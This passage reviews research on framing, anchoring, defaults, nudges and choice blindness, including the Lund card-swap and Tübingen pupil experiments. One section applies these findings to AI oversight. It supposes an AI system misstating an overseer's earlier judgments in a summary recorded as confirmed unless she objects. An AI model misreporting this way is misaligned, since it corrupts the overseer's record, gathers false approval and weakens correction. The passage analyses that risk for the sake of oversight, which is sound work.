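The top two rows show the classic comparison, with a gap of 23.7 points. The gap falls to 9.9 points when the descriptions are complete. So more than half of the classic effect depends on what the descriptions leave out, and a smaller part comes from the choice between "saved" and "die".

Omissions can also shift choices far more than the classic problem suggests. In two of the rows, every description uses the word "saved" and every statement is accurate, yet 11.3% choose the gamble in one and 62.0% in the other. Changing the vocabulary as well raises the share to 82.3%. Someone who chooses which true facts to mention can therefore influence the choice much more than someone who can only reword a complete description.

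*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) defends the people in these experiments more broadly, arguing that a frame often carries information even when the two descriptions are logically equivalent. *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, 2003) found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started out full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the cup used to be fuller. Likewise, a doctor who mentions a treatment's survival rate may be hinting that the rate is good.

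They also argue that a rational person need not have a complete ranking. Suppose someone thinks a point of quality is worth somewhere between two and three points of comfort, and has never settled on a more exact figure. Offered one extra point of quality or two and a half extra points of comfort, she has no preference. If the wording leads her to choose one, she hasn't made an error, because neither option was better by her own standards.

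This is a good defence of the chooser in the disease problem, but it doesn't cover the pairs of bets, where most people accepted a deal that was worse whatever happened. If it is right, her answer is also poor evidence of what she values, because she had no settled view and the wording determined her choice. People seem divided about whether such inconsistency matters. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently, and that hearing the arguments barely changes their minds. But Kahneman, as Gaines recounts, remembered public-health officials responding with "embarrassed silence" when they met the same inconsistency in their own answers.

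### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known study of anchored valuations, *Coherent Arbitrariness*, in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a dollar price and said whether they would pay that much for each product. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy them.

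The digits are effectively random, but students with high ones offered more. Those in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The general level of a student's prices was therefore arbitrary, but their relative prices were sensible, since almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines and more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

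In another experiment, people considered a hypothetical offer of either 10 or 50 cents for listening to an unpleasant noise, then named the payment they would want. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about one and a half times as much as those who had considered 10, and everyone sensibly asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Few people know what half a minute of noise is worth, so the first number they considered could determine their price. They could then keep their later answers consistent with their earlier ones.

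Ariely and colleagues concluded that a market could appear to reflect stable preferences even when its price level had an arbitrary starting point. McKenzie and colleagues are less troubled by this, arguing that someone with imprecise values has to start somewhere and that it is rational to stay consistent afterwards. Either way, an observer who saw only the consistent later answers could not tell that the level was arbitrary.

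Other researchers had trouble finding effects this large. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tried the procedure and found very weak anchoring with ordinary consumer goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

Maniadis and colleagues also explained why a striking first result deserves caution. Suppose that one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and that experiments confirm true hypotheses 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, experimenters will confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so a positive result has only a 64% chance of being right. If an independent experiment of the same quality also confirms the hypothesis, the chance rises to about 97%.

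Despite these failures, Sangsuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka (2019) combined earlier studies with new replications and concluded that anchors do affect what people will pay, across different procedures and groups. The size of the effect in the original study remains doubtful. Some students in that study offered more than three times as much as others for the same keyboard.

Anchors have much stronger effects on estimates of unfamiliar facts. Klein and colleagues asked people to estimate the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York and the number of babies born daily in the United States. Each question came with a figure that was far too high or far too low. The anchors shifted estimates on all four questions in all 36 samples, with overall effect sizes between 1.17 and 2.42. But Klein and colleagues also told people which side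 of the figure the true answer was on, which gave them some reason to take the figure seriously. A social security number gives no such reason, and shoppers usually have some idea of what chocolates cost. The lotteries are harder to explain this way because few people know what a lottery is worth to them, though the stated prizes and odds give them other numbers to start from.

### What happens when people do nothing

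In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide about organ donation. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Nearly everyone counted as a consenting donor in most countries where citizens had to opt out, but only a small minority did where people had to sign up.

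In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues replicated the default effect in Johnson and Goldstein's hypothetical organ donation scenario. They did not find it in a related experiment about receiving health information, where the positive or negative wording of the question affected answers instead.

Defaults had a similar effect when real money was at stake. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change, compared with 49% among those hired shortly before it. Most of the automatically enrolled also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the cautious default fund, which few employees had chosen for themselves. So the default got more people to save, but some of them probably saved at a lower rate than they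 would have chosen.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The average effect size was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect was 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

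Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why defaults work: keeping the default takes less effort (ease), people may read it as a recommendation (endorsement), and they may treat it as what they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (endowment). According to query theory, people also think first of reasons to keep what they already have. Two trained coders rated how far each study's design relied on each explanation. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but ease made no measurable difference.

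That last result probably reflects the design of the experiments more than the effect of effort, because in nearly all of them opting out was about as easy as staying in. Outside the laboratory it can be much harder. In Chile, people who didn't want to be organ donors at first only had to tick a box, but later had to produce a notarised statement. The ratings were also rough, and Jachimowicz and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative.

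### Whether a default changes what people want

A person who keeps a default may have come to prefer it, may have preferred it all along, or may not have got round to deciding. One way to tell is to make people choose without a default. Johnson and Goldstein did this with a third group, and 79% agreed to donate their organs, almost the same as the 82% under the opt-out default. Most people therefore seem to have been willing to donate already, even though fewer agreed under the opt-in default.

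Gabriel Carroll and colleagues (2009) found something similar at a company that required new employees to decide whether to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own. Within three months, employees were saving about as much as earlier hires had after two and a half years. Many of those earlier hires must have wanted to save but put it off.

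The later records also suggest that defaults change what people get more than what they want. James Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American pension plans over a longer period. Employees who had to sign up often did so eventually, and many who had joined automatically took their money out when they changed jobs. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income, and a further default that increased contributions each year added 0.3%. Only 40% of the employees subject to that second default accepted the first increase. Many people therefore opt out when a default starts to cost them noticeably more. The effect would probably have lasted better if automatic enrolment had turned people into committed savers.

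Organ donation shows an even wider gap between recorded choices and actual outcomes. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) found that switching to an opt-out system did not raise donation rates in five countries, including Argentina, Chile and Wales. Registering consent is only one step towards a transplant. Doctors usually still ask the family, and relatives can learn little about what the patient wanted from the fact that she never opted out.

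Defaults may still change minds. Someone who takes a default as expert advice may well come to agree with it, and few of these studies asked people about their views afterwards. But high acceptance of a default is poor evidence of agreement, because people who agree with it and people who have never thought about it look the same in the data.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults and frames are both nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and their prices largely the same. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants. In its corrected version, the average effect was a d of 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, including defaults, had larger effects (0.54) than giving information (0.34) or reminders and similar help (0.28). But Mertens and colleagues found signs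 of publication bias, and calculated that if the bias was severe, the true average could be as low as 0.08.

Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal later that year, with a title that claimed "no evidence for nudging" after correcting for publication bias. They fitted many statistical models to the same data. Some assumed no publication bias, some assumed that journals prefer significant results, and others allowed for small studies to report larger effects. They averaged the models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The corrected average effect was 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The evidence favoured no average effect for information and reminders, and was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice.

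Some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. The data set combined default enrolment, food labels, reminder letters and many other interventions, and Maier and colleagues found that the true effects varied widely. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues, responding to the same meta-analysis, argued that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects from such a mixture. Corrections for publication bias are also unreliable when effects vary this much. Small studies may report large effects because journals selected them or because researchers used small samples to test stronger interventions, and these explanations can be hard to distinguish statistically.

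Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem by obtaining the results of every trial from two American nudge units, teams that run behavioural trials for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people, and the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% relative to the control group. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, or 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to publication bias, made worse by small samples in the academic trials.

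The government figure is probably the best available estimate of what a typical nudge achieves, but it is of little use for judging defaults, because the units mostly redesigned letters, emails and forms, and hardly any of their trials changed a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias in studies of defaults and found, if anything, that large effects were missing from the literature. Adding the studies that seemed to be missing raised their estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. Their method can't settle whether the literature is biased, because it assumes that unbiased results would spread evenly around the average and works badly when effects vary as much as these do. The pension records are better evidence that defaults can have large effects, because they cover an entire workforce, so publication bias could not affect which workers were counted.

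### Where the effects are large

Defaults have the largest well-documented effects on what people end up with. Differences of 30 or 40 percentage points are common when people have no strong view, the default looks like advice or the status quo, and nothing prompts them to decide. Most of these conditions hold for an overseer who has to confirm a pre-filled verdict. The effects shrink when people must make an active choice, distrust whoever set the default, or find it expensive to keep.

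Framing effects in the disease problem are moderate and very reliable, at roughly 24 to 30 percentage points in the large recent samples. They are smaller on average across other risky choices (d = 0.31 in an older meta-analysis). Describing the options completely cuts the effect by more than half, while describing them selectively can more than double it.

Anchors strongly affect people's estimates of facts they don't know, particularly when the anchor seems informative. An obviously random number has a weaker and less certain effect on what people will pay for familiar goods. Reminders and redesigned letters usually shift the share of people who act by a percentage point or two, which is worthwhile for a government writing to millions of people but would rarely change any one person's decision.

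## Choice blindness, and whether people notice the swap

Frames, anchors and defaults influence a person before she answers, whereas choice blindness experiments change her answer afterwards. In early experiments, most people accepted the change without complaint, and the researchers concluded that they hadn't noticed it. Recent evidence suggests that many people notice the change but don't mention it.

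### The double-card trick

Choice blindness got its name from an experiment with swapped faces at Lund University in Sweden. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, told 120 participants that they were interested in choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two black-and-white photographs of women, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice.

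Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces. For the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other woman. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the cards down, slid over the card hidden behind the chosen photograph and covered that photograph with his sleeve. About two seconds after the chosen face disappeared from view, the participant was looking at the rejected face and explaining why they liked it.

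Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and reacted to 46 of them, or 13%, as they happened. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign that a participant thought something was wrong as a reaction, not just a clear complaint.

The researchers then interviewed everyone in stages, first asking whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd and eventually revealing the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed something could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. A correct pick counted even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. By this generous count, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Very few had volunteered anything before hearing about the trick. Ending the interview after the question about oddities would have added only one detection.

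Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time detected more swaps, but five seconds gave no clear advantage over two. Some participants saw pairs of fairly similar women and others saw pairs that raters had judged less alike, but similarity made no difference overall to how many swaps they detected. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants immediately objected to no more than 27% of the swaps.

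These rates depend on people having no reason to be suspicious. Someone who catches one swap starts watching for more, and the detection rate fell when Johansson and colleagues excluded all trials after a participant's first detection. The researchers also had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them.

Detection rates were similar or somewhat higher in earlier computer versions, where two pictures changed places on the screen while the participant moved the cursor towards one of them. People detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces. Eye-tracking in the last experiment showed that people looked at the pictures before and after choosing, so they weren't simply ignoring them.

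### Explaining a choice they had not made

Three raters scored the explanations from the card experiment for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and those of swapped ones. The two sets were also similar in length, amount of laughter and number of people who could give no reason. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of explanations.

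A remark such as "she has a nice face" could apply to either woman in a pair, so it can't show which choice the speaker had in mind. Johansson and colleagues therefore looked for remarks that fitted only one of the two faces. Some people named a feature that only the substituted face had. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. If he believed it, he was confabulating, which means sincerely giving a reason that cannot have been the real one. Other people named a feature that only the original face had, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. They were evidently still giving their original reason, even though they didn't object to the photograph.

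In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for subtler differences in a new set of recordings. The title refers to a 1977 article in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that the reasons they give are often plausible guesses. The 80 participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations given after undetected swaps with 228 explanations of real choices on more than 30 measures, including pauses, pronouns, hedges such as "I suppose", and word patterns that other researchers had associated with lying.

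They found two differences, both in the longer explanations, where the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. People used slightly more nouns (8.9% of their words against 7.8%) and positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%) when explaining a real choice than when explaining a swapped one. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and with so many measures, a couple of differences that small could easily arise by chance.

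If genuine and invented reasons sound alike, people may produce both by looking at the option in front of them and working out why someone would choose it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who reads an overseer's written reasons to check that she thought carefully about her rating. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the shorter explanations averaged only 20 words and people describing an attractive face tend to mention the same few features whether or not they chose it.

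### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Faces could be a special case, since people often struggle to say what distinguishes one stranger from another. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, ran a similar experiment with 180 shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, who tasted two jams and smelled two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. The experimenter turned both jars upside down while putting them back on the table, so a shopper who went back to the jar she preferred got the product she had liked less.

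Shoppers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps for both jam and tea, and claimed to have noticed another 6% or 7% when asked at the end. For a further 12%, they remarked that the second sample was stronger, sweeter or otherwise different, without realising it was the wrong product. If all of these count as detections, shoppers detected 33% of the jam swaps and 32% of the tea swaps. They caught more swaps between very different products than between similar ones. But even when the swap replaced cinnamon-apple jam with grapefruit, or a mango tea with one that smelled of aniseed, they objected at once no more than a fifth of the time.

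Hall and colleagues had promised half of the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting them to pay more attention. The promise made no difference to detection for jam, but for tea, detection fell from 46% without a gift to 20% with one. Hall and colleagues thought it more likely that some shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice swaps they had missed, but added that a gift might make people less willing to complain. If so, some of the shoppers recorded as not noticing had noticed but were too polite to say so.

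The moral survey covered opinions that people might be expected to know well. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

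Some of the statements on the first page of the survey were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of the same statements underneath. People's ratings didn't change, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to strongly agree that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each person to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain the ratings. To prevent misunderstandings, he also restated the opinion in a question ("so you do agree that...?").

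People corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot and about 47% in all, usually by saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of people accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know people's original views agreed unanimously that 53% went on to argue clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Few of these people had been close to neutral. The undetected reversals moved their recorded opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even people who had marked 1 or 9 missed the reversal 31% of the time.

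The Lund group later altered answers on a political survey in a similar way, and other researchers have swapped people's ratings of AI-written text.

### The objection that people notice and say nothing

All of these detection rates depend on what people chose to say. James Moore and Patrick Haggard, neuroscientists at University College London, pointed out in a commentary published alongside the 2006 article that a participant might suspect she has the wrong photograph but be unwilling to tell the experimenter.

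Moore and Haggard also thought that the task encouraged people to go along with the swap, because few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive. A participant who gets the wrong face can conclude that her action failed to produce what she wanted, or she can think of new reasons that make it seem successful. Thinking of new reasons is easier when the experiment is artificial and the choice is trivial. They suggested testing decisions that matter more, such as moral ones, or giving people independent evidence that their choices would sometimes go wrong.

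Hall and the rest of the Lund group replied in the same issue. They had by then tested nearly 500 people, many of whom were astonished to learn about the swaps. In the 2005 experiment, they had described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to everyone who hadn't yet voiced a suspicion. Of the participants who had detected nothing, 84% said they would have noticed it. The group found it very odd to think that these people might have noticed the swaps and said nothing.

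The 84% figure is weaker evidence that people missed the swap than the researchers supposed, because someone who noticed a swap and kept quiet can truthfully say that she would notice one. People's surprise is better evidence. So is their continued denial after the experimenter had explained everything and given them an easy chance to say they had noticed, since anyone who had kept quiet out of politeness then had little reason to continue.

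In one of the later Lund experiments, Hall and colleagues asked shoppers how confident they were in their choice. The average was about 8 out of 10 whether or not an undetected swap had taken place. Shoppers who privately suspected they had the wrong jam should have been less confident. The moral survey made corrections easy, since everyone has ticked a wrong box before, and it tested the kind of opinion that Moore and Haggard had asked for. People corrected far more of the changes than they had with faces or jam. The experiment can't show whether they noticed more because they cared about the issues, or were more willing to speak up because saying "I must have misread" doesn't accuse anyone.

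### The Tübingen experiments

In December 2025, researchers from Tübingen and Zurich published two experiments that tested whether people notice a swap without reporting it, which is called covert detection (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*). In both experiments, participants chose between pictures on a computer while a camera measured their pupils. For eight of the 30 pairs, the computer then showed them the picture they hadn't chosen. They had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice aloud. Nobody had told them to expect errors or asked them to report any.

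Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything about the experiment had been special, explained the swaps, and gave everyone a sheet of all 30 pairs on which to mark the ones they thought had been swapped. This test was more thorough than the one in Lund, where only people who claimed to have noticed something got to look through the photographs.

The 41 participants in the first experiment judged colour photographs from what they believed was an online competition. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% afterwards, and they rarely marked unswapped pairs. Of the swaps they had not reported at the time, they later identified 83% (115 of 138). Ten participants had reported no swaps at all, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 out of eight, as many as the other participants did.

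The second experiment had 23 participants and used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in Lund. People reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they identified only 43%. They later identified 29% (20 of 68) of the swaps they hadn't reported.

| What the researchers swapped | Reported at the time | Reported then or later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (Lund, 2005) | 13% | 26% at most |
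| Jam (Lund, 2010) | 14% | 33% |
| Tea (Lund, 2010) | 14% | 32% |
| Moral opinions (Lund, 2012) | 41% | 47% |
| Colour photographs on a screen (Tübingen, 2025) | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen (Tübingen, 2025) | 60% | 72% |

(The jam and tea totals include shoppers who said only that the second sample seemed different.)

The researchers asked people why they had kept quiet and let them pick several answers. Nine of the ten who never spoke up in the first experiment had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Of 13 others who had reported some swaps but not all, 11 had thought they might have pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected a fault in the program. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two swaps, then calmly gave reasons for choosing pictures she had not picked.

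Eight of the ten participants who had kept silent about the swap admitted that they had made up reasons for the wrong pictures. They knew the reasons were invented, so these were not confabulations in the usual sense. A fluent explanation therefore does not show that someone missed the swap, even though the ease with which people explained the wrong faces made the Lund experiments seem more remarkable.

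### What the pupils add

Pupils widen when people are surprised, and people can't easily prevent it. If a person's pupils widen at the wrong picture even though she says nothing, some part of her has probably registered the mismatch. The Tübingen researchers matched the pictures for brightness, which also affects pupil size, and compared each person's pupil size after a swap with her pupil size when the correct picture appeared.

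In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap, even when they didn't report it, and the widening did not differ significantly between swaps they reported at the time and swaps they let pass. The best candidates for real blindness are the swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. The first experiment had only 16 of these with usable recordings, from 11 people. Pupils widened less than half as much as they did for reported swaps, and their size was not significantly different from normal. With so few trials, the result is compatible with no reaction and also with one as large as for reported swaps. In the second experiment, pupils did widen significantly after such swaps.

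Pupil size can't show whether the people in the second experiment were aware of anything. They may have noticed the swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their brains may have reacted to the unexpected picture without any conscious awareness. A 2023 study by Philip Pärnamets and members of the Lund group also found wider pupils after swaps that people accepted. The researchers attributed this to extra mental effort and concluded that people had been unaware of the swaps. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* rejects that interpretation, partly because the 2023 study didn't test what people remembered afterwards.

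Some of the difference in pupil size might instead come from the fact that people were always looking at a picture they had rejected after a swap, and at one they had preferred otherwise. Neither side can easily exclude this explanation. The signal was also weak for any single trial. Using pupil size alone, the researchers could tell swapped from unswapped pictures 65% of the time in the first experiment and 61% in the second.

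### How far the result reaches back to Lund

The Tübingen paper calls its evidence of covert detection "conclusive". It is very good evidence that covert detection happens and was common with colour photographs. In the first experiment, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the wrong pictures before anyone had told them about the swaps. It is less clear how many people in the Lund experiments noticed and kept quiet.

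One reason for caution is that the Tübingen study swapped the pictures by computer, not by sleight of hand. When a computer shows the wrong picture, a slip of the finger or a software fault is an obvious explanation. In Lund, a participant pointed at a photograph and watched a person slide it towards her. If the face then looked unfamiliar, it was easiest to assume she had misremembered it, and she might sincerely have come to believe that. The Tübingen researchers agree that people's reasons for staying silent probably differ between the two settings, but they see no compelling reason why covert detection should occur only on computers.

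Participants in Tübingen also went through eight swaps instead of three. In the first experiment, only 24% of them reported the first swap, but reports became more common as the swaps accumulated. Someone unsure about the first wrong picture could be quite sure by the fifth, and then reinterpret the earlier ones.

Hindsight is a more serious concern, because people knew about the swaps by the time they filled in the sheet. A participant could look at a pair, decide which picture she would have chosen, remember talking about the other one, and correctly mark a swap she had missed at the time. People may also not want to admit they were fooled. In the second experiment, 11 of the 20 people with a recorded answer mentioned the swaps before the explanation, but all 22 who answered the question afterwards said they had noticed. The paper's interpretation is that many had thought the swaps were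 part of the experiment, but the result could equally show how readily people claim to have known something once they have heard it.

But participants could also notice a swap and then fail to mark it on the sheet. In the second experiment, they marked only 53% of the swaps they had reported a few minutes earlier, because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. So the 29% of unreported swaps that they marked is probably lower than the share they had noticed.

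These figures allow a rough estimate of how many unreported swaps people had noticed. Suppose people mark 53% of the swaps they noticed and 9% of the swaps they missed, the same rate at which they wrongly marked ordinary pairs. If they noticed a share p of the unreported swaps, they should mark 0.53p + 0.09(1 − p) of them. Setting this equal to 0.29 makes p a little under one half. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives about 96%. Hindsight would make both estimates too high, but they would be too low if saying something aloud helps people remember it. The estimates suggest that people silently noticed most of the unreported swaps when the pictures were memorable, and perhaps half when the pictures were of strangers' faces.

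The Lund experiments used strangers' faces, a convincing trick and few swaps, all of which made people more likely to really miss the swap. Some of the 87% who seemed not to react in 2005 had probably noticed something, but the Tübingen results don't show that most of them had.

### When people speak up

People are more likely to report a swap when they are confident in their choice. In the Tübingen experiments, each extra point on a nine-point confidence scale multiplied the odds that a person would report a swap by about 1.5 for photographs and 1.7 for faces. Confidence was less strongly related, or unrelated, to whether they could identify the swap afterwards. It therefore seems to affect whether people report a swap more than whether they notice it. Someone who found the two pictures equally good may see that they have the wrong one and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. Several participants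 described their decisions this way, and one called it "a 50:50 decision".

Similarly, people in the moral survey corrected more reversals of strong opinions than of mild ones, particularly on current issues. But people who described their moral views as strong in general were no better at catching reversals. Being politically active helped more with current issues than with abstract principles.

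People seem to notice more swaps when the subject is familiar or personal. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps. In another experiment, people answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and caught almost every change. Offering money has not improved detection in the same way. In the first Tübingen experiment, half of the participants were told that good choices would improve their chances in a prize draw, and they reported no more swaps than the others.

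Moore and Haggard had suggested giving people evidence that things might go wrong. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, a study of 77 students in Chile. The students chose between faces on a computer and justified each choice by clicking a button, such as "eyes", "nose" or "I chose the other card". The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, as in Lund.

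After the eighth pair, most students saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher then spent three minutes on the problem. With some students he acted confident and capable, and with others he admitted he didn't really know how to deal with it. A control group saw no error.

| Group | First swap, before the error | Second swap, after the error | Third swap |
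|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| No error | 13% | 13% | 29% |

The effect on the second swap was large, but each group had fewer than 30 people, and by the third swap the differences were no longer statistically significant. In two further experiments, students got a poor impression of the laboratory or the experimenter before they started. Marchant and colleagues say that doubts about the experimenter again made people more likely to report swaps.

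Their explanation is that people combine an uncertain memory of their choice with an expectation that experiments run properly. A participant with a strong expectation trusts the screen over her memory, but watching a researcher struggle with a computer makes her trust her memory more. The result fits both readings of choice blindness, because seeing an incompetent researcher could make people look more carefully or make them more willing to report a swap they had already noticed.

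The first column of the table is evidence against the idea that people stay silent mostly out of politeness. These students could report a swap without contradicting anybody, by clicking a button that appeared every time, and they still reported only about one in eight. Marchant and colleagues also note that personality measures of compliance and of wanting to make a good impression have consistently failed to predict who reports swaps, though the Tübingen researchers describe that evidence as mixed. People who blame their own memory or a slip of the finger have a reason other than politeness to stay silent.

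How researchers question people can affect detection more than whether a button is available. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and others in which people detected 80% of swaps when an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had made their choice, and 33% without the interview.

### Where silence counts as agreement

Many review procedures treat a lack of objection as approval. Suppose an AI system summarizes judgments an overseer made last week, misstates one, and records the summary as confirmed unless she objects. If she reads it and says nothing, the error is confirmed whether or not she noticed it, but the remedy depends on whether she did.

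If she didn't notice, making it easier to object won't help much. Asking her to justify the judgment won't reliably expose the error either, since people explain answers they never gave about as fluently as their own. Someone can find the error only by comparing the summary with a copy of her original answers that the system could not alter, or by asking her to judge the case again without showing her what she supposedly said.

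If she noticed and kept quiet, her judgment is intact and only the record is wrong. The organisation can recover her real view by asking for it directly, telling her that summaries sometimes contain errors, and having her confirm each item. The Chilean experiment suggests that such reminders need repeating, because the effect of one bad experience had weakened within a few minutes. It also suggests that a system could be harder to correct if its overseer has rarely seen it make a mistake, because she has more reason to blame her own memory.

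She may also have noticed the discrepancy and accepted it because the case was close or she trusted the written record. She then agrees with the summary in a sense, but only because she read in it that she had already agreed. Counting her silence as a second, independent judgment in favour would be a mistake.

If people notice a swap but don't say so, the estimate of how far a false record changes what people think should be lower, but the estimate of how much false approval a system could collect stays the same. A model trained on the summary would learn from the wrong judgment in all three cases. The risk is greatest for close calls on unfamiliar material, where people are least confident and least likely to object. It is much smaller for firm judgments an overseer makes about something she knows well, although in the moral survey even people who had marked the end of the scale accepted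 nearly a third of the reversals.

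## When an accepted answer becomes a lasting view

Someone who accepts a false record of her own answer might forget it by the next day and keep her original view, or she might come to believe the false answer. Researchers have tested this by swapping people's choices or survey answers and then asking the same questions again. People's later answers often shifted towards the false ones, and in one pair of experiments about half of the shift remained a week later. Broader loyalties, such as which candidate people supported, shifted much less reliably.

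### Learning one's opinions from one's own record

The usual explanation comes from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. Bem held that people often learn what they think the same way they learn what others think, by looking at what they have said and done. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) used this theory to explain how the effect of a swapped answer could last.

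Suppose a survey form shows that a woman agreed with raising petrol taxes, when she had actually disagreed. She has no reason to suspect the form, so she infers that she supports the increase. When a researcher asks her why, she thinks of some reasons, and having reasons makes the view seem more like her own. If the question comes up again, she remembers the recorded answer and her arguments for it, and bases her new answer partly on them.

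Each step is sensible given what she knows. A form she filled in herself is usually good evidence of what she thought, and Strandberg and colleagues don't regard people who rely on it as irrational. But nobody has told her anything new about petrol taxes.

The theory fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often guess at the reasons for their own judgments. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, recounts one of their experiments. One group watched a film in a quiet room, and another watched it beside noisy construction work. The second group said the noise had spoiled their enjoyment, yet rated the film as highly as the first group did.

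### What a choice reveals about an existing preference

Psychologists long believed they had simpler evidence that choosing changes preferences. In the free-choice paradigm, introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Researchers attributed this "spreading" to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which people supposedly relieve by deciding that the chosen item was better.

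Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. It requires only that ratings are imprecise and that ratings and choices both partly reflect what people like.

Suppose Jane's true liking for painting A is 7 out of 10 and for painting B is 5, while John's is the reverse. On the first rating, each by chance gives both paintings a 6. Jane then chooses A and John chooses B, from which the researcher can infer which painting each already preferred. When they rate the paintings again, they will on average give their true values, so Jane gives A a 7 and B a 5, and John does the opposite. Each has raised the chosen painting by a point and lowered the rejected one by a point, although neither likes either painting any more or less than before.

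Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings still spread apart, in favor of the items people later chose.

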